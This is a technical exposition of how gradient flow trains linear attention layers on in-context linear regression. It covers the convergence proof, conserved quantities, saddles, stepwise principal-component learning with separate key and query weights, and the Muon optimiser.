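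### From the layer to one matrix and one number

The proof begins by putting all the relevant weights into a single vector $\theta$ of length $(d+1)^2$, made from the columns of

$$\begin{pmatrix}U&p\\r^\top&u\end{pmatrix}.$$

The prediction is then a quadratic form,

$$\hat y=\theta^\top H\theta,\qquad H=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}0&x_q\\x_q^\top&0\end{pmatrix}\otimes\frac{EE^\top}{N}.$$

The Kronecker product $\otimes$ replaces each entry of the first matrix with that entry times the whole second matrix, and its eigenvalues are the products of the two matrices' eigenvalues. The first matrix's nonzero eigenvalues are $\|x_q\|$ and $-\|x_q\|$. The matrix $EE^\top/N$ has no negative eigenvalues and at least one positive one. So $H$ has eigenvalues of both signs, and $\hat y$ is not a convex function of the weights. The paper states that $H$ has at least $d+1$ negative eigenvalues, but this requires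 at least $d$ examples. With fewer, $EE^\top$ has rank $N+1$, so $H$ has only $N+1$ negative eigenvalues.

The earlier argument about $\theta$ and $-\theta$ shows that the squared loss is non-convex. A non-convex prediction would not be enough to show this, because the square of a non-convex function can be convex, as with $-z^2$ and its square $z^4$.

Writing the prediction this way gives the gradient flow in one line,

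$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-2\,\mathbb E\big[(\theta^\top H\theta-w^\top x_q)\,H\theta\big],$$

and the rest of the reduction consists of computing this expectation block by block. As shown earlier, the gradients for $p$ and $r$ vanish when both blocks are zero, so both blocks remain zero. Zhang and colleagues prove this by direct calculation, writing out the case of $p$ and leaving $r$ as similar.

For $r$ to stay at zero, both the mean and the third moments of $w$ must vanish, as in the sign-flip argument. For example, a one-dimensional coefficient that equals 2 with probability $\tfrac13$ and $-1$ with probability $\tfrac23$ has mean zero, but its cube has mean 2, so $r$ would generally move away from zero.

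The later paper *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* uses the same fact to justify leaving these blocks out of its model. For mixtures of regressions, Jin and colleagues later proved that both blocks stay at zero, assuming the hidden vectors average to zero.

Only $U$ and $u$ remain, and with $A=uU^\top$ the loss is

$$L=\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\Lambda+\tfrac12u^2\operatorname{tr}\big(\Gamma\Lambda U\Lambda U^\top\big)-u\operatorname{tr}\big(\Lambda^2U^\top\big).$$

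Differentiating gives $d^2+1$ coupled equations,

$$\frac{dU}{dt}=-u^2\,\Gamma\Lambda U\Lambda+u\Lambda^2,\qquad \frac{du}{dt}=-u\operatorname{tr}\big(\Gamma\Lambda U\Lambda U^\top\big)+\operatorname{tr}\big(\Lambda^2U^\top\big).$$

They are easier to read in the eigenvector basis of $\Lambda$, where $\Lambda$ and $\Gamma$ are both diagonal, with entries $\lambda_i$ and $\gamma_i$. The entries of $U$ then affect one another only through $u$:

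$$\frac{dU_{ii}}{dt}=u\lambda_i^2\,(1-\gamma_i\,uU_{ii}),\qquad \frac{dU_{ij}}{dt}=-u^2\gamma_i\lambda_i\lambda_j\,U_{ij}\quad(i\neq j).$$

While $u$ is positive, the off-diagonal entries of $U$ shrink. Each diagonal entry $U_{ii}$ moves towards the value at which $uU_{ii}$ equals $1/\gamma_i$, the corresponding entry of $\Gamma^{-1}$.

Gradient flow learns high-variance directions much faster than low-variance ones. When the weights are small, $U_{ii}$ grows at a rate proportional to $\lambda_i^2$, so with variances 4 and 1, the higher-variance coordinate's entry grows 16 times as fast. For a given $u$, an entry approaches its target at rate $u^2\gamma_i\lambda_i^2$, which is 49 times as large for the higher-variance coordinate when prompts have ten examples. For very long prompts, $\gamma_i$ is close to $\lambda_i$, so the rate is roughly proportional to the cube of the variance, and a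 direction with a tenth of the variance takes about a thousand times as long to converge. Shorter prompts reduce this difference because every $\gamma_i$ contains the same trace term.

### A conserved difference

The rescaling symmetry described earlier creates a difficulty for the proof. If $uU$ is held fixed, $u$ could in principle become tiny while $U$ becomes huge, or the reverse. A conserved quantity rules this out. Multiply the equation for $U$ by $U^\top$ and take the trace, and multiply the equation for $u$ by $u$. The right-hand sides are the same, so

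$$\operatorname{tr}\Big(\frac{dU}{dt}U^\top\Big)=u\,\frac{du}{dt},\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\big(\|U\|_F^2-u^2\big)=0.$$

The difference $u^2-\|U\|_F^2$ stays constant throughout training. Under the theorem's assumption, $\|U\|_F$ and $u$ both start at $\sigma$, so the difference is zero and $u^2=\|U\|_F^2$ at all times.

This conservation follows from the symmetry. Replacing $u$ by $cu$ and $U$ by $U/c$ leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component along the direction in which this rescaling moves the weights. Gradient flow moves against the gradient, so its motion has no component along that direction either.

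The argument comes from the theory of deep linear networks, which are stacks of layers with no nonlinearity between them. *Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) defines a balanced initialisation for such stacks, notes that gradient flow keeps it balanced, and requires exact balance in its main convergence theorem. Under balance, the flow of the separate layers also determines a flow for their product alone. The attention layer has the same property. Let $B=uU$, which is the transpose of the preconditioner $A$, and let $K$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $B$. Balance gives $u^2=\|B\|_F$, and substituting this into the equations for $u$ and $U$ gives

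$$\frac{dB}{dt}=-\|B\|_F\Big(K+\langle K,\hat B\rangle\hat B\Big),\qquad \hat B=\frac{B}{\|B\|_F}.$$

Here $\langle K,\hat B\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries of $K$ and $\hat B$. The loss is a convex quadratic in $B$, and gradient flow directly on $B$ would be $dB/dt=-K$. Training the two factors instead multiplies all movement by the current size of $B$ and also doubles the component that makes $B$ longer or shorter. The resulting direction still always lowers the loss, so non-convexity can prevent convergence only at $B=0$, where that multiplier is zero.

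A balanced flow therefore has only two kinds of fixed point, the all-zero weights and the weights with $uU=\Gamma^{-1}$. Apart from the origin, the unbounded families of saddles described earlier have $u=0$ and a nonzero $U$, so they are unbalanced and the flow cannot stop at them. Zhang, Singh and colleagues also find two fixed points for layers with several heads and merged key and query weights in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (2025).

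### Staying away from zero

Zhang and colleagues use the condition on $\sigma$ to rule out the one remaining obstacle, the origin. A layer with $u=0$ predicts zero for every query and has loss $\frac12\operatorname{tr}\Lambda$. The condition makes the loss start below this value, and gradient flow never increases the loss, so $u$ can never reach zero. Since $u$ starts positive, it stays positive.

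With $S=\Theta\Theta^\top$, the starting loss is

$$L(0)=\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\Lambda+\tfrac12\sigma^4\operatorname{tr}(\Gamma\Lambda S\Lambda S)-\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda^2S).$$

The last trace equals $\|\Lambda\Theta\|_F^2$ and is positive. The improvement is of order $\sigma^2$ and the cost is of order $\sigma^4$, so the improvement is larger if $\sigma$ is small. A standard inequality for traces bounds the cost and gives

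$$L(0)-\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\Lambda\;\le\;-\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\|\Lambda\Theta\|_F^2\,\big(2-\sqrt d\,\sigma^2\|\Gamma\|_{op}\big).$$

The theorem's condition makes the right-hand side negative.

To obtain a convergence rate, the proof also needs a definite distance from zero. If the weights are small, the layer cannot do much better than always predicting zero, and under balance the improvement is at most $\sqrt d\,\|\Lambda\|_{op}^2u^2$. The improvement never falls below its starting value, so $u$ cannot become too small:

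$$u^2\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma^2\,\|\Lambda\Theta\|_F^2}{2\sqrt d\,\|\Lambda\|_{op}^2}\,\big(2-\sqrt d\,\sigma^2\|\Gamma\|_{op}\big)\qquad\text{for all }t\ge0.$$

The factor $\sqrt d$ in the theorem's condition comes from the choice of inequality. Since $S$ has no eigenvalue above 1, a more careful estimate gives $\operatorname{tr}(\Gamma\Lambda S\Lambda S)\le\|\Gamma\|_{op}\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda^2S)$, so $\sigma^2\|\Gamma\|_{op}<2$ is enough.

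For this kind of start, convergence requires no upper limit on $\sigma$. A balanced flow cannot reach the origin in finite time, because the origin is itself a constant solution and two different solutions of these equations cannot meet. The flow also cannot approach the origin as $t\to\infty$. In the eigenvector basis, the diagonal entries of $U$ start nonnegative because $S$ is positive semidefinite, and their equations keep them nonnegative while $u>0$. Close to the origin these entries all grow, so they cannot shrink to zero.

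The weights also stay bounded, because the loss grows without limit as $B$ does. By a classical theorem of Łojasiewicz, a bounded gradient flow on a polynomial loss converges to a stationary point, and the minimum is the only one not already ruled out. The condition on $\sigma$ is still useful because it gives the explicit lower bound on $u$, which this argument does not provide.

### The inequality that gives a rate

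A loss satisfies a Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality with constant $\mu>0$ if

$$\|\nabla L\|^2\ge\mu\,(L-L_{\min}).$$

The gradient can then be small only where the loss is close to its minimum. Along gradient flow the loss falls at rate $\|\nabla L\|^2$, so the inequality gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(L-L_{\min})=-\|\nabla L\|^2\le-\mu\,(L-L_{\min}),\qquad L(t)-L_{\min}\le e^{-\mu t}\big(L(0)-L_{\min}\big).$$

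This does not require convexity. But the inequality cannot hold for all weights of this layer, because the gradient is zero at the origin, where the loss is above its minimum. Zhang and colleagues prove it only for the weights that the flow passes through, using the lower bound on $u$.

Let $D=uU-\Gamma^{-1}$ be the distance from the target. The excess loss and the gradient with respect to $U$ are

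$$L-L_{\min}=\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\big(\Gamma\Lambda D\Lambda D^\top\big),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial U}=u\,\Gamma\Lambda D\Lambda .$$

In the eigenvector basis these become sums over the entries of $D$:

$$L-L_{\min}=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\gamma_i\lambda_i\lambda_j\,D_{ij}^2,\qquad \Big\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial U}\Big\|_F^2=u^2\sum_{i,j}\gamma_i^2\lambda_i^2\lambda_j^2\,D_{ij}^2 .$$

Each term in the second sum is $2u^2\gamma_i\lambda_i\lambda_j$ times the matching term in the first. The smallest of these factors belongs to the direction of lowest variance, so a PL inequality holds with constant $2\,\gamma_{\min}\lambda_{\min}^2$ times any lower bound on $u^2$. The published proof compares the two expressions through traces instead and arrives at

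$$\mu=\frac{\sigma^2\,\|\Lambda\Theta\|_F^2\,\big(2-\sqrt d\,\sigma^2\|\Gamma\|_{op}\big)}{\sqrt d\,\|\Lambda\|_{op}^2\,\operatorname{tr}(\Gamma^{-1}\Lambda^{-1})\,\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda^{-1})}.$$

The constant $\mu$ is positive under the theorem's assumptions, so convergence is exponential, but its size predicts training time poorly. When $\Lambda=I$, for example, the two traces make $\mu$ smaller than the entry-by-entry constant by a factor of $d^2$.

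The argument doesn't depend on noiseless labels. Independent label noise with a symmetric distribution adds the noise variance divided by $N$ to each $\gamma_i$ and a constant to the minimum loss, and every step goes through with the new $\Gamma$. The proof also extends to prompts that each have their own input covariance, which Zhang and colleagues treat in a second theorem. They take these covariance matrices to be diagonal, so that each entry of $U$ still has its own equation, and they need a different condition on $\sigma$. The product $uU$ then converges to a diagonal matrix with entries

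$$\frac{\mathbb E[\lambda_i^2]}{\mathbb E[\gamma_i\lambda_i^2]},$$

where the expectation runs over the covariances. This is a single compromise for all prompts, and its effect on predictions is a separate matter.

### Which minimum the flow selects

As the excess loss goes to zero, $uU$ converges to $\Gamma^{-1}$. This alone leaves a curve of possible limits for $u$ and $U$, one for each way of splitting $\Gamma^{-1}$ between them. Balance determines the split because it keeps $u^2=\|uU\|_F$ throughout training. Therefore $u^2$ converges to $\|\Gamma^{-1}\|_F$, and $U$ converges to $\Gamma^{-1}$ divided by the limit of $u$.

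With variances 4 and 1 and ten examples, $\Gamma^{-1}$ is $\mathrm{diag}(0.204,0.625)$ and its Frobenius norm is about 0.66. The weights end at $u\approx0.81$ and $U\approx\mathrm{diag}(0.25,0.77)$. $\sigma$ and $\Theta$ affect the path and the time taken, but not this limit. If training started with a different value of $\|U\|_F^2-u^2$ and reached a minimum, the weights would end elsewhere on the curve and make the same predictions.

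The theorem states that the limit is a global minimum of the population loss over all the layer's weights. The proof in the paper's appendix minimises the loss only over $U$ and $u$, with $p$ and $r$ fixed at zero. It does not compare the result with layers in which $p$ and $r$ are nonzero, so it does not establish the full claim.

The statement is still correct, because the sign-flip argument applies to this exact layer and shows that nonzero $p$ and $r$ cannot lower the minimum. The convergence proof therefore needs an optimality result from outside the paper to support its full claim.

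### One dimension, solved exactly

In the one-dimensional case from the beginning, with variance 1 and ten examples, $\Gamma$ is the number 1.2 and the equations are

$$\frac{du}{dt}=U(1-1.2\,uU),\qquad \frac{dU}{dt}=u(1-1.2\,uU).$$

The theorem's start is $u=U=\sigma$, because the only positive semidefinite number of norm 1 is 1 itself. The two weights then remain equal, and $v=u^2$, which is also the preconditioner, satisfies

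$$\frac{dv}{dt}=2v(1-1.2\,v).$$

This is the logistic equation, familiar as a model of population growth with a limited food supply. Its solution is

$$v(t)=\frac{v_\infty}{1+\big(\frac{v_\infty}{v(0)}-1\big)e^{-2t}},\qquad v_\infty=\frac1{1.2}\approx0.833 .$$

If $u=U=0.1$ at the start, then $v(0)=0.01$ and the preconditioner reaches half its final value at $t=\frac12\ln(82.3)\approx2.2$. Time is the step size multiplied by the number of steps, so this would take roughly 220 steps with a step size of 0.01. The table compares the exact loss with the upper bound from the proved PL constant.

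| Time | $u^2$ | Loss | Proved upper bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.434 | 0.480 |
| 2 | 0.332 | 0.234 | 0.471 |
| 3 | 0.692 | 0.095 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 0.811 | 0.084 | 0.453 |
| 5 | 0.830 | 0.083 | 0.444 |

The loss falls slowly at first because the weights start small and change at a rate proportional to their size. Most of the drop happens between times 1 and 3. Starting with weights ten times smaller delays the drop by $\ln 10\approx2.3$, so even very small initial weights delay it only moderately.

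The size condition here is $\sigma^2<2/1.2\approx1.67$. Starting from $u=U=2$ violates it and gives an initial loss of 6.1. But under the logistic equation, $v$ also converges to 0.833 from above, so the flow still converges to the minimum.

The sign of the start, by contrast, matters. Suppose $U=-u$, for example $u=0.1$ and $U=-0.1$. The start is balanced, but it is outside the family that the theorem allows. The equations preserve the relation $U=-u$, and now

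$$\frac{dv}{dt}=-2v(1+1.2\,v),$$

so both weights shrink to zero. The loss decreases from 0.510 to 0.5, the loss of always predicting zero, and goes no lower. The layer begins with a gradient step in the wrong direction, and the quickest way to reduce the error is to make that step smaller. Only starts exactly on this line end at the saddle. The sum $u+U$ obeys

$$\frac{d(u+U)}{dt}=(u+U)(1-1.2\,uU),$$

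so near the origin a nonzero sum grows exponentially. From $u=0.1$ and $U=-0.099$ the flow first moves towards the saddle, then turns away and reaches a minimum at which both weights are positive.

For the start at $u=U=0.1$, the PL constant is

$$\mu=0.01\times1.2\times(2-0.012)\approx0.024 .$$

The excess loss actually decays much faster than the bound guarantees. Near the end of training, the distance $v_\infty-v$ shrinks like $e^{-2t}$. The excess loss is proportional to the square of this distance, so it shrinks like $e^{-4t}$, a rate about 170 times the proved one. The excess loss falls by a factor of 1,000 by time 3.9, while the bound guarantees this only by time 290.

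Two steps in the proof account for all of this gap. First, the proof counts only the gradient with respect to $U$. The gradient with respect to $u$ is equally large here, and including it would double the constant. Second, the proof uses a single lower bound on $u^2$, 0.0099, for all of training. This value is accurate at the start, but $u^2$ is 84 times larger by the end. The bound gets worse with smaller initial weights, since making them ten times smaller reduces $\mu$ by a factor of about 100 but adds only 2.3 to the actual training time.

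The comparison through traces is looser in higher dimensions. For example, with ten dimensions, $\Lambda=I$, ten examples, $\sigma=0.1$ and an initial $U$ proportional to the identity, $\mu$ is about 0.0004, but the excess loss eventually decays at a rate of 12.6, roughly 30,000 times faster.

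## Other starting points and separate key and query weights

The convergence theorem of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett applies to a single head with merged key and query weights and a balanced initialization. Ordinary training starts all the weights at random and trains the key and query matrices separately. Zhang, Singh and colleagues dropped several of the theorem's conditions and studied the whole course of training. They found that with merged weights, the loss plateaus once and then falls abruptly. With separate weights, the loss falls in stages, and each stage adds one principal component of the inputs (an eigenvector of $\Lambda$) to the regression the layer performs. Given enough heads, both versions converge to the same preconditioned gradient step.

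### Merged weights from a random start

If $p$ and $r$ are zero in all $H$ heads, the layer predicts

$$\hat y=\sum_{i=1}^H u_i\,g^\top U_i\,x_q .$$

Let $z$ be the vector of all $d^2$ products of an entry of $g$ and an entry of $x_q$. Each product is cubic in the entries of the prompt because $g$ contains products of inputs and labels. Head $i$ sums the entries of $z$, weighted by the entries of $U_i$, and multiplies the sum by $u_i$. The layer therefore computes the same function as a two-layer linear network with input $z$ and one hidden unit per head. Zhang, Singh and colleagues trained the layer and the network from the same initial weights on the same prompts, with four-dimensional inputs, 31 examples per prompt and eight heads, and the two loss curves matched closely.

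A conservation law from the theory of linear networks keeps $u_iu_j-\operatorname{tr}(U_iU_j^\top)$ constant for every pair of heads. For $i=j$, this is the conserved difference from the balanced-start proof. If all the weights start at a small size $\epsilon$, these constants are of order $\epsilon^2$ and become negligible once the weights have grown. The matrices $U_i$ are then nearly proportional to one another, $U_i\approx u_iM$ for a common matrix $M$ of norm 1, and the layer behaves like one balanced head with $u^2=\sum_i u_i^2$. A small random start therefore approximately produces the balance that the theorem assumes. Extra heads affect the path only through the total size of the starting weights.

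Near the origin the flow is almost linear:

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}\approx\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda^2U_i),\qquad \frac{dU_i}{dt}\approx u_i\Lambda^2 .$$

The weights grow like $e^{\|\Lambda^2\|_Ft}$, so the plateau lasts for a time of about $\ln(1/\epsilon)/\|\Lambda^2\|_F$. For $\Lambda=I$ and a vanishingly small start, Zhang, Singh and colleagues solve the whole path. The preconditioner is $\sigma(t)I$ with

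$$\sigma(t)=\frac{e^{2\sqrt d\,t}}{\big(1+\frac{d+1}{N}\big)\big(e^{2\sqrt d\,t}-1\big)+\sqrt d/\epsilon^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the starting norm of the list of value weights $u_1,\dots,u_H$. In one dimension this is the logistic curve found earlier. With unequal variances there is no known formula for the full path. In simulations the matrices $U_i$ first lined up with $\Lambda^2$ and later rotated to $\Gamma^{-1}$ as the loss fell.

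Zhang, Singh and colleagues count two fixed points, leaving out the unbalanced saddles described earlier. At each of those saddles, as at the origin, some small change in the weights lowers the loss to second order. By a standard theorem, gradient flow avoids saddles of this kind from almost every starting point, and the conservation law keeps the weights bounded. So while $p$ and $r$ are zero, gradient flow with merged weights reaches $\Gamma^{-1}$ from almost every starting point, whether the initial weights are large or small, balanced or unbalanced.

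### The blocks that still start at zero

Zhang, Singh and colleagues draw $u_i$ and $U_i$ at random but still start $p_i$ and $r_i$ at exactly zero. They prove that these blocks stay zero, for the same reason as in the single-head case. They therefore do not simulate a start in which every weight is random.

The linearised equations give some idea of what such a start would do. For one head,

$$\frac{dp}{dt}\approx\Lambda^2r,\qquad \frac{dr}{dt}\approx\Lambda^2p .$$

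So $p$ and $r$ also grow from small values, at a rate of at most $\lambda_1^2$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest input variance. In two or more dimensions, $u$ and $U$ grow faster, at the rate $\|\Lambda^2\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j^4}$. With ten equal variances, this rate is $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ times $\lambda_1^2$. If the initial values are small enough, $p$ and $r$ are then still negligible when $u$ and $U$ leave the plateau. Since $p$ and $r$ also decay near the minimum, training from such a start should still end at $\Gamma^{-1}$.

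With variances 4 and 1, however, the two rates are 16 and 16.03, and making the start smaller hardly helps. With these variances and ten examples per prompt, the loss has a local minimum with $u=U=0$. If $u$ and $U$ start at exactly zero, they stay there, and $p$ and $r$ almost always flow to that minimum. The same happens if $u$ and $U$ start very small compared with $p$ and $r$. So if all the weights start at random, training has a positive probability of ending at the rank-one step instead of $\Gamma^{-1}$.

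The zero blocks also depend on the task distribution. In one experiment, Zhang, Singh and colleagues gave 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training prompts the same fixed task vector and drew the task vectors for the rest from $N(0,I)$. With these repeated tasks, the gradients for $p_i$ and $r_i$ no longer vanish. The training loss just after the first abrupt drop was lower when more prompts shared the fixed task, because the layer could store that task in its weights. Zhang, Singh and colleagues leave the theory of this case to future work.

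### Separate weights learn one component at a time

Now let each head have its own key and query matrices. The simplest case has rank one. Head $i$ consists of a number $u_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a query vector $q_i$, and $k_iq_i^\top$ takes the place of $U_i$:

$$\hat y=\sum_{i=1}^H u_i\,(k_i^\top g)\,(q_i^\top x_q).$$

Here too, some weights start at zero and provably stay there, namely $p_i$ and the entry of the key vector that multiplies the label.

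The vector $z$ splits into $d$ blocks, each equal to $g$ times one coordinate of the query. The key vector applies the same $d$ weights to every block, so it is a convolutional filter with stride $d$. The query vector combines the $d$ results, and $u_i$ scales the total. The layer is therefore a sum of $H$ three-layer convolutional linear networks, with the same cubic features as input. If $H\ge d$, it can represent every preconditioner that the merged layer can, and the extra factor changes only the path that training takes.

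Write $B=\sum_iu_ik_iq_i^\top$ for the transposed preconditioner and $R=\Lambda^2-\Gamma\Lambda B\Lambda$ for what remains to be learned. Gradient flow gives

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=k_i^\top Rq_i,\qquad \frac{dk_i}{dt}=u_iRq_i,\qquad \frac{dq_i}{dt}=u_iR^\top k_i .$$

Let $e_1,\dots,e_d$ be the eigenvectors of $\Lambda$, ordered from the largest variance to the smallest, and let $\lambda_j$ and $\gamma_j$ be the matching eigenvalues of $\Lambda$ and $\Gamma$. Zhang, Singh and colleagues prove that for every subset $S$ of the eigenvectors there are fixed points with

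$$B=\sum_{j\in S}\frac1{\gamma_j}\,e_je_j^\top,\qquad \mathcal E=\operatorname{tr}\Lambda-\sum_{j\in S}\frac{\lambda_j^2}{\gamma_j}.$$

At such a point, the layer uses the optimal step along the directions in $S$ and ignores the others. There are $2^d$ choices of $S$, from the empty set, where the layer predicts zero, to the full set, which gives $\Gamma^{-1}$.

The paper does not prove that this list is complete, but when the variances are all different, a change of variables does. Let $\tilde B=(\Gamma\Lambda)^{1/2}B\Lambda^{1/2}$. The excess error is the squared distance from $\tilde B$ to a diagonal matrix with entries $\lambda_j/\sqrt{\gamma_j}$. At a fixed point, the difference between the two matrices must be orthogonal to $\tilde B$ on both sides. This forces $\tilde B$ to be diagonal, with each diagonal entry equal to either $\lambda_j/\sqrt{\gamma_j}$ or zero.

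From a small initialization, training visits only $d+1$ of these points. While all the weights are small, $R$ is close to $\Lambda^2$, so $k_i$ and $q_i$ grow fastest along $e_1$. One head grows faster than the others and learns $e_1$. This removes $e_1$ from $R$, so growth is then fastest along $e_2$, and so on through $e_d$.

To describe each step, Zhang, Singh and colleagues assume that the growing head points exactly along the next eigenvector, that its three parts have equal norm, and that the remaining heads stand still. The equations then reduce to one,

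$$\frac{du}{dt}=\lambda_j^2u^2\,(1-\gamma_ju^3),$$

and $u$ rises to $\gamma_j^{-1/3}$. The equal norms follow from another conservation law, which keeps $\|k_i\|^2-\|q_i\|^2$ and $\|k_i\|^2-u_i^2$ constant. The alignment is an ansatz, which the authors motivate with the linearised equations and check by simulation. If the heads start exactly on different eigenvectors with equal norms, the reduced equation is exact. There is no proof that a random start comes close to this arrangement.

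Another reason the components are learned in order is that out-of-order fixed points are easy to leave. If a head has learned $e_2$ while no head has learned $e_1$, its $u$ is already large, and a second-order calculation shows that a small turn of its key and query towards $e_1$ grows exponentially. A head that has learned $e_1$ is stable against turning towards $e_2$.

The simulations used four dimensions, 31 examples, four heads, and input variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The formula for $\mathcal E$ gives plateaus at errors of 1, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21, and a final error of 0.14. The error curves from six random starts levelled off at these values, and numerical solutions of the reduced equation closely matched the value weights in the run examined. The key vectors turned to a new eigenvector at each drop in error.

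During the plateau after $m$ drops, the layer predicts

$$\hat y=g^\top\Big(\sum_{j=1}^m\frac1{\gamma_j}e_je_j^\top\Big)x_q .$$

For very long prompts this tends to $w^\top\sum_{j\le m}e_je_j^\top x_q$, the correct answer for the part of the query that lies along the first $m$ components. Zhang, Singh and colleagues call this in-context principal component regression, after the method that regresses only on the directions in which the inputs vary most. The match is approximate because the usual method finds the components from the data set at hand, whereas the layer stores the eigenvectors of $\Lambda$ in its weights and applies them to every prompt. The layer also shrinks each coefficient, as $\Gamma^{-1}$ does.

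### Why the plateaus are so long

With merged weights, the plateau lasts for a time proportional to $\ln(1/\epsilon)$. In a rank-one head with separate weights, each factor's growth depends on the product of the other two. While $u$ is small, the reduced equation is roughly $du/dt=\lambda_j^2u^2$, and the wait is about

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_j^2\,u(0)} .$$

The merged layer also has an advantage after its first drop, because all the entries of $U$ share one $u$. Once the high-variance direction has made $u$ large, the other entries start to grow at a normal pace. With separate rank-one heads, each new component depends on a head whose $u$ is still close to zero, so it grows slowly at first.

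The table compares the merged and separate layers on the running example, with variances 4 and 1 and ten examples, by the time at which each coordinate's multiplier reaches half its final value. The merged layer starts with $U$ proportional to the identity and $u=\|U\|_F$ equal to the stated size. The separate layer has one head on each coordinate, with all three norms starting at that size.

| Starting size | Merged, variance 4 | Merged, variance 1 | Separate, variance 4 | Separate, variance 1 |
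|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.53 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 99 |

Between its two drops, the error of the layer with separate key and query weights stays close to 1.73, the error of the best rank-one step. Starting with weights ten times smaller makes the second drop happen eleven times later, but delays the merged layer by only about 0.3.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues also varied the starting size, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-1}$ for merged weights and from 0.02 to 0.8 for separate ones. Larger starting sizes shortened all the plateaus. At the largest sizes the plateaus disappeared and the loss decayed smoothly and exponentially for both layers, so the staircase depends on a small starting size. Intermediate sizes gave a mixture of the two shapes.

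The timing of the later drops also varied more between runs. The wait before the model learns a component depends on how large the next head's weights are when the previous drop ends, which depends on the random start and the training since then. For the same reason, equal variances do not always remove the steps. With variances of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, some runs still had a plateau between two equal components because one head started smaller. Other runs had no such plateau.

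The pattern held under several changes to the set-up. In 32 and 64 dimensions with 127 examples, the curves were noisier but had the same general shape. The plots for these dimensions cover 10,000 and 20,000 training steps for the merged layers and 400,000 for the separate ones. With a softmax, merged weights again gave one drop in the loss and separate rank-one weights gave several.

They also trained the layers to predict every label in a 31-example prompt from the examples before it, instead of only the last label. In the formulas, this replaces $1/N$ with its average over prompt lengths 1 to 31, which is about 0.13. The trained preconditioner therefore matches the one for prompts with a fixed length of about 7.7 examples, so the many short prefixes make the layer take a considerably smaller gradient step than 31 examples would require.

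### Rank, head count and the end point

In practice, key and query matrices usually have a rank $R$ above one but below $d$. Each head then has $R$ key-query pairs that share one $u_i$. The first pair has to grow together with $u_i$, which takes time proportional to $1/\epsilon$. When the next pair in the same head starts to grow, $u_i$ is already large, so that pair's key and query grow exponentially and take time proportional to $\ln(1/\epsilon)$.

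Long plateaus should therefore occur only when a new head has to start learning, after every $R$ components. Zhang, Singh and colleagues tested this in eight dimensions with nine heads and 31 examples, using variances proportional to $1,\frac12,\dots,\frac18$. With $R=1$, there were plateaus after $0,1,2,\dots,7$ components. With $R=2$, the clear plateaus came after 0, 2, 4 and 6 components, and with $R=4$, after 0 and 4. (The paper's text places them where $m$ "divides" $R$, but the plots show them where $m$ is a multiple of $R$.) Higher rank shortens some of the plateaus without changing the fixed points.

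A single head with full-rank key and query matrices is the extreme case. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses such a head from a small initialization in which both matrices have an identity form. The matrices then stay diagonal in the eigenvector basis of a fixed covariance matrix, so training only rescales them along fixed directions. This initialization makes the equations tractable by removing the alignment stage, which Zhang, Singh and colleagues handle with an ansatz and do not prove.

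Whether the layer can reach $\Gamma^{-1}$ depends on the product $RH$, the largest rank that $B$ can have. In the first version of their paper, Zhang, Singh and colleagues require $RH\ge d$ so that limited capacity does not interfere with the dynamics. Under that condition, the global minimum is the same as for merged weights.

With $RH<d$, the best $B$ keeps the $RH$ components of highest variance and drops the rest. This follows from the change of variables above, because the best low-rank approximation of a diagonal matrix keeps its largest entries, and $\lambda_j/\sqrt{\gamma_j}$ increases with $\lambda_j$. Li and colleagues reached the same answer for symmetric matrices, but by this argument that restriction is unnecessary here. The trained layer would still take one preconditioned gradient step, but with a singular preconditioner. With two rank-one heads, the staircase in the four-dimensional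 simulation would end halfway down, at an error of at least 0.38.

Even when $RH\ge d$, no theorem guarantees that training with separate key and query weights reaches the global minimum from a random start. The saddle-avoidance theorem does not apply because, near a plateau where the unused heads are close to zero, the loss falls only at third order. Since the differences between $u_i^2$, $\|k_i\|^2$ and $\|q_i\|^2$ are conserved, a head can shrink to exactly zero only if all three start out equal, which has probability zero for a random start. This does not rule out every other saddle.

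Most later theory has kept the key and query weights merged in one matrix. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* does so too, though it notes that merged and separate weights can follow very different training paths. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* also fixes the value matrix at the identity. The squared loss is then convex, as in the earlier low-rank model, so it has no saddles to cause a plateau. Such a model can describe where training ends, but it cannot explain how long the plateaus last when a layer's value, key and query weights all train together.

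### An optimiser that learns the components together

The staircase also depends on gradient descent. Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V4, averages each weight matrix's gradient over recent steps, then changes the nonzero singular values of that average to approximately 1 while keeping the singular vectors. Each step then moves the weights about as far in directions where the gradient is weak as in directions where it is strong.

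*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyzes spectral gradient descent, a simplified version of Muon that computes the singular values exactly and omits the averaging. In a two-layer linear network with small initial weights, ordinary gradient flow learns components one by one, and takes a time proportional to $1/s$ to escape the saddle before a component of strength $s$. Spectral gradient flow learns all the components at the same speed and finishes each in a time proportional to $\sqrt s$, so the weakest finish first. The square root appears because two factors grow together at constant speed until their product is $s$.

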